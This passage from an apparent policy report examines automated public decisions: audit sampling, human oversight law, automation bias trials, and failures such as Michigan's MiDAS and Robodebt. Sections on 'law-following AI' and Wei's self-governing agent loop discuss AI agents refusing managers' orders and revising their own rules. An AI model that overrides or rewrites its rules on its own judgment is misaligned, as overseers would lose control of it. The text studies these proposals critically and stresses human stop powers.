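Checking the returns that software flags reveals different errors from checking those it passes. An office might receive a million returns, of which its software flags 100,000. If officials find nothing wrong in 70,000 of these, the risk rules are too broad. That finding does not show whether the software missed errors in the 900,000 returns that nobody read.

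The random selection fills that gap. If officials examine 2,000 unflagged returns and find 40 wrong assessments, the estimated error rate is 2%, or about 18,000 people. Because of sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 2.6%. The sample is much worse at finding rare errors. A faulty rule that affects one return in 10,000 would harm 90 people, and a sample of 2,000 would miss it about four times out of five. The fourth step is useful here because an official who notices something odd in the returns of one profession can pull more of them.

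These checks meet the premises better than a program that checks itself does. An official can ask the taxpayer for receipts and so get information the software did not have. She applies tax law rather than the risk score, and she can change the result. The law also requires tax offices to avoid both understating taxes and levying them unjustly. Software that looks for lost revenue will probably not flag a taxpayer who forgot a deduction, but an official examining a random return can find errors in either direction. Random examination also keeps some staff in practice at assessing a whole return by hand.

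The tax administration runs these checks itself, though they work from outside the model. The statute does not fix the size of a "sufficient" sample, and it directs authorities to take cost into account. An authority under pressure to save money therefore sets the level of its own control. It must also keep details of the system secret where publishing them could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. This is reasonable, since taxpayers who knew the thresholds could stay just below them, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the sample is large enough or the testing serious. Taxpayers at least receive an assessment they can dispute, unlike most people whose data the police analyse.

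### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The tax safeguards catch software that departs from the law by mistake, but they do little when management wants something unlawful. An office with human staff has modest protection against this, because an unlawful programme needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may object, refuse or tell a journalist. If AI agents replace those people, the office loses that protection.

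Advocates of *law-following AI* want developers to build AI agents that refuse to break the law even when the person in charge tells them to. Suppose the law gives claimants fourteen days to answer a letter, and a manager tells an AI agent to close every claim after three days. A law-following agent would check the instruction against the statute, refuse to close the claims early, and report the conflict, whereas a merely obedient agent would close them.

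Law-following AI controls itself, but it also limits the office that uses it. The standard comes from legislation, not from the office giving the order. The agent's information is weaker, since it may have only what the office has given it. Its power is weaker still if the office can change its instructions or replace it with a more compliant model. The German judgment is relevant here because an office that adopted law-following AI voluntarily could also drop it. A legal duty to use such systems would remove that option.

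One objection is that the law is often unclear. The fourteen-day rule is an easy case, but lawyers might disagree about whether a manager can lawfully instruct the agent not to accept a hospital stay as an excuse for a late application. Advocates can answer that the agent should refuse only in clear cases and pass doubtful ones to a person. Similarly, German civil servants must report their doubts about an order to a superior, and usually have to carry it out if a higher superior confirms it.

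A more political objection is that refusal gives a veto to software, and indirectly to the company that trained it. An elected government might be unable to carry out a lawful policy because a supplier's model has misread a statute, and a single error could stop payments to thousands of people at once. But a refusal need not be final. The agent can halt only the disputed step and send its reasons to a named official, and a court can settle the question if the dispute continues. This works only if the office still has staff who can handle the claims in the meantime.

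A law-following AI that misreads a statute will make the same error when it carries out an order and when it checks the order. It may also miss unlawful programmes that reach it in small, harmless-looking parts. One agent might draw up a list of claimants, another send letters and a third close the files, and none of them would see the whole scheme. Tests can measure how often an agent refuses unlawful orders if somebody outside the office writes the orders and splits some of them into parts.

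### AI agents that govern themselves

A broader proposal would have an AI agent manage its own conduct. Wei's *AI Autonomous Governance* distinguishes execution autonomy, which is deciding how to carry out a task, from governance autonomy, which is deciding whether the task is right and what to do when something goes wrong. An agent can be very good at carrying out tasks and still have no governance autonomy.

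Wei's solution is a *governance loop* with three stages. Before acting, the agent reviews whether its plan is lawful and reasonable and how risky it is. While acting, it watches for and responds to departures from the plan or its norms. Afterwards, it reviews what happened and uses the lessons to revise its goals and rules. An agent closing dormant benefit claims, for example, would first check that the law allows closure, then stop if claimants' replies showed that many were in hospital, and later propose a longer waiting period.

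According to Wei, the tests, monitoring and failure reviews that software teams already use mainly check whether a task succeeded, while the governance loop checks whether the action respected the relevant norms. Wei applies the loop to AI agents that write code and rates every stage of their governance as only partly present. For example, the agents run in restricted environments and have to pass tests, but do not review whether the goal itself is acceptable. Wei based this assessment on general descriptions of such agents in 2025 and did not test any particular product.

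Wei does not want people to trust the loop on its own. An agent must be transparent, open to independent audit, and subject to human intervention, and harm must be traceable to a responsible party. The agent would start by giving advice, then act within a narrow, low-risk area, and gain more freedom only after passing audits. It would lose some of that freedom after repeated audit failures or a serious incident. Humans would always keep the power to set values, revise the rules, and stop the system in an emergency.

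The proposal is most convincing where it relies on outside auditors. They would have no ties to the developers, the operators or the body that authorises the agent, and they would stage violations to see whether the loop reacts. This answers much of the independence argument, but it also means that the assurance comes mainly from the auditors. The loop helps by stopping some errors early and leaving records for the auditors to examine.

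The final stage of the loop is harder to defend. If an agent updates its own rules after each task, it is a self-learning system of the kind the EU court excluded from passenger screening. Wei holds that humans cannot fully delegate the revision of rules, which leaves open how much they may delegate. It would be safer for the agent to suggest changes and an official to approve them, but an official who receives hundreds of suggestions a week may approve them without much thought.

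Wei bases the idea of self-governance partly on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that people who share a resource can make and enforce rules without an outside authority. One weakness of the comparison is that an AI agent in a benefits office loses nothing when it wrongly closes a claim, whereas users of a shared fishery have a reason to watch one another because they lose their catch if their rules fail.

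Wei offers numerical targets only as illustrations, and they would leave much unsettled in public administration. One would require that, in at least 90% of actions with significant effects, the agent's stated reasons match the record of how it decided. An agent in an office that makes 100,000 such decisions a year could meet this target and still give misleading explanations to up to 10,000 people. Wei acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how to ensure that explanations are faithful. Another target is an emergency stop within ten seconds, which would limit further damage but would not reopen claims the agent had already closed.

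The loop also covers only one system at a time. If an error passes from one agency's AI agent to another's, each may find that it followed its own rules. Wei accepts that such cases need oversight above the level of the single system, by someone who can examine the connections between agencies and decide which agency must correct the error.

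## What human oversight of automated decisions achieves

Lawmakers around the world have made *human oversight* a central safeguard for automated decisions. Human oversight is a person's power to understand, correct, stop or overrule a system's output. Unlike a system that checks itself, a person does not necessarily share the system's errors, but this advantage disappears if she accepts whatever the system proposes.

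### Approving, monitoring and withdrawing

Under *approval of each case*, often called a human in the loop, a decision takes effect only when an official adopts it. In a housing benefit office, for example, software might propose a wrong refusal, and a caseworker can stop it before it affects the tenant. This requires staff time for every file, including the great majority in which the software is right.

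Under *monitoring with power to intervene*, the system decides alone while an official watches the results. She might notice that refusals in one district have doubled in a week, halt those cases and reopen them. One person can cover thousands of decisions this way, but she sees only problems that show up in the figures she watches, and some tenants will already have lost money by the time she intervenes.

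The *power to withdraw a system*, by switching it off and returning the work to staff, usually lies with managers or ministers. It deals with faults that a reviewer of single cases cannot fix, such as a rule that contradicts the statute. A caseworker may overrule that rule in her own cases, but the system will keep refusing her colleagues' claimants. Withdrawal is practical only if the office still has staff who can do the work, which the Dutch agency for traffic fines no longer had.

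Most laws on human oversight concern the individual case, and so does most of the research.

### What would make oversight meaningful

An official can formally comply with a rule requiring human approval while signing 300 refusals a day without opening the files. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, guidelines and related documents and sorted them by what they require of the person involved.

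Twenty of them, all passed or proposed laws, restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. The best known is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. With several exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Read literally, such a rule doesn't cover a decision with even token human involvement. Twelve of the laws also let people ask for a human to reconsider the decision afterwards. That puts the burden on the person harmed, who may not know about the right or, as in Michigan's unemployment system, may have only days to respond.

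Another fourteen documents stress that officials must keep their discretion. Ten of these concern risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare, including the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The last seven documents require human involvement to be "meaningful". None defines the word in detail, but Green finds three common requirements. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to overrule the system, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information without depending on the output. A caseworker who sees only a risk score and an "approve" button cannot meet the last requirement, but might with the applicant's lease and payslips and twenty minutes to read them.

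An office can provide all of this and still have reviewers who miss errors. Some guidance therefore warns that if officials agree with a system too often, the law should treat its decisions as fully automated. But the rate of disagreement is a poor measure of how well officials review decisions. Suppose software gets 2% of 10,000 decisions wrong. A perfect reviewer would overrule it 200 times. A reviewer who overruled it 1,000 times to prove her independence would be wrong at least 800 times.

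A better measure would be whether reviewers overrule the right cases. To check this, the office can mix in files whose correct outcome it already knows and count how many wrong proposals the reviewers catch and how many right ones they reject. The test works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. The high-risk category covers sensitive fields such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission has estimated that between 5% and 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

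The *provider*, the company or body that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

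Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that result from automation bias. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's advice although other evidence contradicts it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that the provision will do much to reduce that bias.

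One reason is the way the Act divides responsibility. Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. But the duty concerning automation bias applies only to the provider. Suppose an asylum authority buys software that scores applications for signs of fraud. The provider can put a warning on the screen and show the evidence beside the score, but the authority decides how many files each officer must finish in a day and whether managers complain about slow officers. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, research traces automation bias to individual, motivational and organisational causes as well as to design. The provider could therefore do everything Article 14 requires, and its software could still be used in an office where the workload makes automatic approval almost inevitable.

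Awareness of automation bias is also a modest aim. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. A person can know that she tends to over-rely on a score but not have time to check it.

Enforcement is even harder, because to prove that overseers were biased, a regulator would have to show that they accepted wrong outputs, and for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. If an authority rejects an asylum seeker and he disappears, no record will show whether the rejection was correct. The Act's risk categories also don't take into account whether a system's design encourages over-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will add detail to the Act to refer to the latest research on automation bias. They also ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself, which would mean judging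 how overseers perform as well as what they have been told.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green's criticism goes beyond the wording of any one law. He argues that people cannot reliably do the task that oversight policies assign them, and that the policies therefore legitimize flawed systems without making them safer.

Green supports the claim about people with studies of police, judges and volunteers in experiments. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores favored release, and they have made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same score. In several experiments, explaining how a system reached its output increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

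Green explains this by drawing on older research on industrial automation. An office adopts software because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one, especially if the reviewer cannot see how the machine made it. The argument is weaker where the reviewer has information the machine lacks. Green acknowledges one such real-world result, from an evaluation in Allegheny County that found staff were able to override many of the tool's errors.

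The argument about legitimacy is clearest in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges may use COMPAS in sentencing. COMPAS is a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Despite its concerns about the score's errors and biases, the court allowed its use on condition that judges used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because a score that never changes a sentence is pointless, while one that does needs to be accurate and fair in its own right, whatever discretion the judge has.

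Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, and the chief called their investigative work "sloppy", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers' work was poor, but they had not chosen to buy the software. Similarly, Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that sorts job seekers, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

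The blame argument does not depend on how well reviewers perform. Even a perfect reviewer could make it harder to hold a minister responsible for a system that should not exist, such as an accurate one that serves an unjust purpose. Experiments can test the separate claim that people cannot review decisions well, but they should compare the system with a reviewer to the system alone. A reviewer who catches a quarter of a system's errors is a poor safeguard, but she still improves the results unless she introduces new errors.

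### What experiments have found

#### Advice about teachers

Experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias, though Laux and Ruschemeier cite the study among those that demonstrate such bias in public administration. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance together with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Those who were told it came from an algorithm did not defer to it more than the others did.

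A second experiment confirmed this and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this *selective adherence*. A later experiment with civil servants again found no automation bias, but did not reproduce the ethnic pattern.

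Reviewers may still rely too heavily on automated advice despite this result, since people may also rely too heavily on human experts. But the result suggests that a warning about machines could miss the problem. The only bias Article 14 names is automation bias, yet an official who scrutinises advice about some groups and accepts it unchecked for others would be a danger whether the advice came from software or a person.

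#### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on a randomised trial that used real cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Experiments with invented cases cannot show what officials do when a person's liberty is at stake. In Dane County, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature or demand cash bail. In a random selection of cases, the judge also saw the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

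When a judge in the trial demanded bail, nobody learned how the defendant would have behaved after release on a signature, so nobody can count the needless bail orders. Random assignment still lets the researchers compare two ways of deciding. Let *m* be the share of all defendants whom the judge releases and who then misbehave, *g* the share whom the judge releases and who behave well, and *q* the unknown share who would behave well if released. Needless bail orders make up *q* − *g* of all cases, so the judge's error rate is *m* + *q* − *g*. Because chance alone determined which cases came with a score, *q* should be the same in both groups. It cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's, leaving only quantities they can observe.

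The interim data cover 943 cases without the score and 948 with it. The judge departed from the tool's recommendation in about 30% of cases without seeing it and about 24% after seeing it, so the recommendation had some influence. Where the tool recommended bail, the judge demanded bail in 43% of cases without the recommendation and 52% with it. Where it recommended release, the judge demanded bail in 15% of cases without the recommendation and 11% with it. These shifts nearly balanced, and the judge demanded bail in about a quarter of all cases either way. The judge agreed with the tool more often after seeing its recommendation, but the error rate did not change.

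*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, also found little overall effect. But it found suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women regardless of risk and stricter towards men whom the tool rated as risky. Racial differences in the decisions barely changed.

The trial also provides some evidence in favour of human judgement. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that if the tool's recommendations had been final, it would have made significantly more errors than the judge on missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly by requiring bail unnecessarily. A large language model in the judge's place also did worse than the judge. These results are hard to reconcile with Green's claim that people generally make decisions worse when they override algorithms, because the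 judge often overrode the tool and was right to do so on balance. However, the evidence comes from one judge in one county using a simple tool, and a more accurate system would leave a judge less room to improve on it.

In *Man and machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on AI in criminal justice and concluded that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

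#### A risk score in child protection

The most favourable result comes from a county in Colorado. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studied teams of about five social workers who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county can investigate only about 30% of these reports. For 17 months, the researchers randomly divided households into two groups and let the teams see a risk score from 1 to 20 for children in one group only. The score estimated the chance that the child would be in foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available.

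The researchers then looked at hospital records, which the child protection agency does not control. They combined six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment into one index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). That difference is small relative to the variation among all children, but it is about a ninth of the gap between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who did not. Injury admissions were 21% lower, at about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17, though this difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). The researchers had chosen the six measures before the trial but not how to combine them, and several other methods gave similar results.

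The teams achieved this by changing which families they investigated. They did not do it by following the score, since they investigated as many families as before and did not investigate high-scoring children more often. The children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than the equivalent children in the other group, so the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. The improvement came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the team's notes recorded uncertainty.

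The tool's design helps explain this. It summarised the family's past contact with the agency and had no access to the new allegation. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would therefore get a low score, even though state law requires an investigation. The teams heard the full allegation first, then looked at the score and talked until they agreed. Their notes suggest that a quick summary of the past left them more attention for what had changed in the family. This fits the argument that a check needs information the decision did not use, except that here the tool also gave the teams information they lacked.

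Seeing the score may also have corrected a human bias. When teams did not see it, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk scores than other children with similar scores, but the rates were comparable when they did. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

For legal and practical reasons, Grimon and Mills could not include a group in which the score alone decided. They instead used the trial data to estimate the outcome, and concluded that teams with the score would probably have outperformed the score alone. This estimate is less secure than the randomised comparison because nobody observed the effects of automatic decisions on these families.

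In both trials, people made the decision with advice from a machine. Neither trial tested the arrangement used in many automated offices, where software drafts a refusal and an official approves it. The Colorado teams had their own information, a supervisor in the room and time to talk, and a quarter of their discussions lasted fifteen minutes or more. An official working alone through a queue of drafts has much less information, supervision and time, so Green's doubts apply more strongly to her than to the Colorado teams.

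### How many errors a reviewer removes

Whether approval is worth its cost depends on how many errors reach a reviewer and how many she then catches. Suppose an office makes *N* decisions and its software gets a share *e* of them wrong. A share *c* of the wrong decisions reaches a reviewer, who catches a share *d* of those. The number of errors left is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*).

If software makes 10,000 decisions with an error rate of 2%, 200 will be wrong. Suppose the office has time to review 1,000 files properly, and its reviewers catch half the errors they see. If it picks the files at random, the reviewers will see 20 errors on average, catch 10 and leave 190. If it picks files where mistakes are more likely, and 60% of the errors reach the reviewers, they will see 120, catch 60 and leave 140, so the same staff will correct six times as many mistakes.

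The formula leaves out the harm reviewers can do by overruling correct decisions, which are far more common than wrong ones. The last column of the table shows the result if reviewers overrule 1% of the correct decisions they look at.

| Review | Errors caught | Errors left | Errors left if reviewers spoil 1% of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 files at random | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| 1,000 files, chosen to reach 60% of errors | 60 | 140 | 149 |
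| All 10,000 files, catching half the errors | 100 | 100 | 198 |
| All 10,000 files, catching a tenth of the errors | 20 | 180 | 278 |

When reviewers wrongly change correct decisions at this low rate, random review achieves nothing, and careful review of every file achieves almost nothing. The figures are invented, and an office whose reviewers rarely make this mistake would do much better. But the calculation shows how conscientious human oversight can still be useless. As the software becomes more accurate, reviewers have fewer errors to find and more correct decisions to spoil.

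The last row shows what may happen when an office spreads its reviewers' time over every file. If a proper review takes twenty minutes, 1,000 files take about 333 hours. The same hours spread over all 10,000 files allow two minutes for each. Even if the reviewer never changed a correct decision to a wrong one, she would have to catch 30% of the errors at that speed to match the targeted review.

An office can still estimate its error rate by reviewing a random sample of decisions, as German tax offices can, but only if the reviewers are thorough. If 2% of decisions are wrong and reviewers catch only half the errors, they would find 10 in a sample of 1,000, and the office would estimate its error rate at 1%.

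### Review with too few reviewers

Staffing is already affecting the debate over human oversight. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because, after cutbacks, the department no longer had the staff and contractors for it. He wanted the tools to do the work "and then report back to us" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

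Rojas would give an AI agent minimal privileges and a minimal role, and would let it run without a person only where the agency manages risk well, has analysed its networks and monitors them continuously. These conditions are sensible for computer security, his field, and they limit the damage a faulty or hijacked agent could do, but they would not detect a wrong decision. An agent that refused a farmer a loan because it misread his accounts would be acting within its privileges, and its network traffic would look normal.

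At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, defended keeping a human in the loop and argued that whoever hands over a dangerous tool remains responsible for what follows. Most executives in the Market Connections survey said their agency has an approval rule for high-risk actions. If an agency keeps such a rule after losing the staff to apply it, the signature on every file will hide the lack of review, which Rojas's position at least makes visible.

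Researchers have proposed several ways to get more from a small number of reviewers, most of which still need testing in public offices.

Targeting offers the largest gain in the table above, but it depends on finding good signals. To reach 60% of the errors in a tenth of the files, the office must select files in which 12% of the decisions are wrong, six times the average. The software's confidence is a doubtful guide, because a system that has misread a type of lease may still assign high confidence to its decision. Signals from outside the software are more reliable, such as a claimant's complaint, a document that disagrees with a database, or an unusual household. The office could also send refusals to a reviewer more often than approvals, since a wrong refusal may leave someone unable to pay rent.

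Reviewers can also decide for themselves before they see what the software proposes. Green cites experiments in which this step improved people's use of algorithmic advice. Deciding first takes longer because the reviewer does the whole task, so an office might require it only for the random sample it uses to measure its error rate.

A tool may also help more if it supplies information and leaves staff to draw the conclusion. The Colorado score came close to this, because it condensed years of records into a number and left the team to assess the new allegation. In the housing office, such a tool would show the caseworker which payslip conflicts with which tax record, instead of giving her a draft refusal to sign.

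Some agencies require staff to give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval when they override a system. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the system easier, which gives a tired official another reason to accept a doubtful proposal. Agencies could reduce this imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of approvals. Green lists the practice among those that researchers should evaluate, and does not assume that it works.

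Green would also have agencies test how well people work with a tool before using it on the public. Volunteers would try it first, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then officials would try it in a realistic setting. An agency would adopt the tool only if people made better decisions with it and could oversee it as the agency had planned. This test is part of Green's wider scheme of public justification and approval. Monitoring would continue after adoption because officials change how they use a tool over time. For example, a reviewer who at first questions a third of the proposals may be approving nearly all of them within a year. The monitoring would also check whether officials override the system more often for one racial group than another.

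## Who answers for an automated decision and how it can be challenged

Some wrong decisions will reach the public even when officials carefully review a system's output. The people affected need someone who must answer for the mistake and a practical way to get the decision changed.

### Accountability, causation and liability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor, who has to explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, such as a court, parliament or auditor, that can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may face consequences. A ministry that publishes a report about its benefits software has explained its conduct, but it isn't accountable in this sense until somebody can question it about the report and act on the answers.

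Causal responsibility lies with the people whose acts or omissions brought about an outcome. Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty. Suppose a program refuses a tenant housing benefit because a contractor's programmer misread the rules on leases and a manager skipped the tests. The programmer and the manager both caused the refusal. The authority may be liable to the tenant even though nobody on its staff wrote the faulty code, and a minister may have to explain the refusal to parliament even if the program was introduced before she took office.

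Automation makes split responsibility more common, especially where a supplier controls the design. Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, give the example of British school exams in 2020, when an algorithm lowered the A-level results of thousands of students. Amid the public anger, it was unclear whether the government, the exam regulator or the algorithm's developers were ultimately responsible.

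### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm that nobody can fairly be blamed for. People normally hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she could foresee it and had some control over it. A machine that keeps learning follows rules that no programmer wrote, so its maker cannot predict what it will do and its operator may be unable to correct it in time. Neither meets these conditions, and blaming the machine would achieve nothing.

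In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) makes a related argument about government but puts more weight on design. He imagines a city platform that coordinates traffic, energy, policing and budgets and may set its own intermediate goals. Over time, investment shifts towards districts that already do well, and police patrol more heavily where they have already recorded more incidents. The platform works as designed, yet no official can fully explain how it traded one goal against another. Whoever approves its output sees only the effects of choices that others made much earlier.

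The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues instead, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), that blame rarely disappears and tends to fall on the human nearest to the machine, even one who had little control. She compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that the human operator can absorb blame and so protect the technology rather than the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Attention centred on the pilots' errors, although automation had left pilots with less practice in flying by hand. The Detroit officers whose chief blamed them for a false facial recognition match were in a similar position.

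A lawyer might reply that public decisions leave no gap in responsibility, because the deploying authority always answers for them. A benefit refusal is legally the authority's own decision, whatever tool produced it. Even if the authority could not predict what a self-learning system would do, it chose to use the system, and a court or parliament can judge that choice. Similarly, the law can hold the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for a bite he did not foresee. Where the law makes an organisation liable for its staff, a claimant doesn't have to identify which employee was at fault.

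This reply is most convincing about who must answer for a decision and who must pay compensation. But an authority can accept liability for a refusal without being able to explain it, and compensation from a public budget may cost the responsible managers nothing. The reply can be tested against three large failures in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

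Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used its MiDAS software to decide automatically whether many benefit claimants had committed fraud. Claimants received a fraud finding if they did not return a questionnaire or if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, according to Justia's summary of the federal lawsuit *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

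Another fault was that the agency took the wages employers reported for each quarter and spread them evenly across it. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost her job and then claimed benefits for seven would appear to have earned wages while claiming, and to have hidden them. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the method.

According to the Michigan Supreme Court's judgment in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He objected on the agency's website within the time limit. In June 2015, before resolving his objection, the agency took his tax refund. In September it accepted that he had been entitled to the benefits and had concealed nothing, and it later returned the money.

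The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's first review, in 2016, covered 22,427 cases that the computer had decided. It found no fraud in 20,965 of them (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades, a trade union body. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) contains the fullest figures and covers the cases that nobody had appealed.

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
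|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the reversed cases, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone, so these reversals do not mean that 85% of the people owed nothing. Intent mattered because a fraud finding brought heavy penalties on top of repayment. A program can compare two wage records, but an unreturned questionnaire is poor evidence of intent.

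The table also does not measure how much the investigators helped, because cases were not assigned to them at random and the two groups may have differed from the start. Still, a reversal rate of 44% after a person has looked at the file is very poor. An interim count in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) helps explain it. By then the agency had reversed 6,872 findings in cases with some staff involvement, and 72% of those reversals concerned averaged wages. Staff and software had relied on the same faulty method, so adding a person did little to prevent the most common error.

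In 2017 the agency began refunding $20.8 million. Its fund for penalties and interest had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, and MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) links this growth to MiDAS. In the Bauserman case, four of the seven justices held that people can sue the state for money when it violates their constitutional rights, unless another adequate remedy exists. They also held that the state can be liable for its officials' acts whether or not the officials were following state policy. Two of the three dissenting justices thought that only the legislature could create a right to damages. The third would have kept an older test, under which courts could sometimes award damages, and would have refused them in this case.

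The majority's ruling supports the view that the authority deploying a system always answers for its decisions, but in this case redress was slow and partial. A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency had stopped using MiDAS to decide fraud cases. According to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, a notice from the claimants' law firm, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, more than 3,000 people could share the money. The agency had overturned 43,928 fraud findings. Under the terms that the State of Michigan (2023) published, claimants qualified only if the agency had first taken money from them on or after 9 March 2015, a cutoff that probably reflects a six-month time limit for suing the state.

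Individual officials faced few consequences. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the head of the agency moved to "special projects" in January 2017. Claimants sued officials and contractors in federal court. *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023) reports that a divided appeals court sharply criticised the system but cleared the agency's leaders because the claimants had not shown that its procedures broke clearly established law. After a 2019 ruling revived the Bauserman case, the political news service Gongwer observed that the state had never really said whether the software malfunctioned or worked as designed with bad settings.

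A January 2017 law requires a person to verify fraud findings by Michigan's unemployment agency, but the agency's problems with due process continued. In 2025 a court approved a settlement of about $55 million over money the agency had collected from claimants between March 2020 and April 2024. According to FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan unemployment agency will pay $55M to workers under class-action settlement*, the agency collected the money without following the proper process.

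Michigan's unemployment agency launched a new claims platform, MiUI, on 9 November 2026, after shutting its old system for a week to move the records. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that state officials want the platform to automate standard procedures so that staff have more time for complex claims. The agency's director told CBS News that people who filed after the shutdown might get a notice saying they were late, and that staff would be "working through that" (*What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system*).

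### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which treated silence as agreement to a debt, made almost the same arithmetical mistake as Michigan on a larger scale. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover alleged overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, explains that the scheme relied heavily on *income averaging*.

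Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half. His tax record shows A$26,000. Averaging that over 26 fortnights makes it look as if he earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which he truthfully reported no income. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the calculation produces an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 in total, though he owes nothing. Benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight, and an annual average cannot show that unless their income was steady.

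The department sent debt notices without human oversight, according to The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'*. Between 2015 and 2019, it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, the trade site Mortgage Business reported. It collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The government that set up the later inquiry says there were more than 500,000 victims.

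Officials had ample warning of problems with the scheme, which had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Some ignored advice that it might be illegal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous decisions in which the first level of the administrative tribunal rejected income averaging. The department could lose these cases and continue the scheme because a first-level ruling decided one person's debt and did not bind the department in the next case. The department stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts only in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

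The government's 2020 settlement of a class action was worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in repaid money and cancelled debts. In September 2025 a later government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

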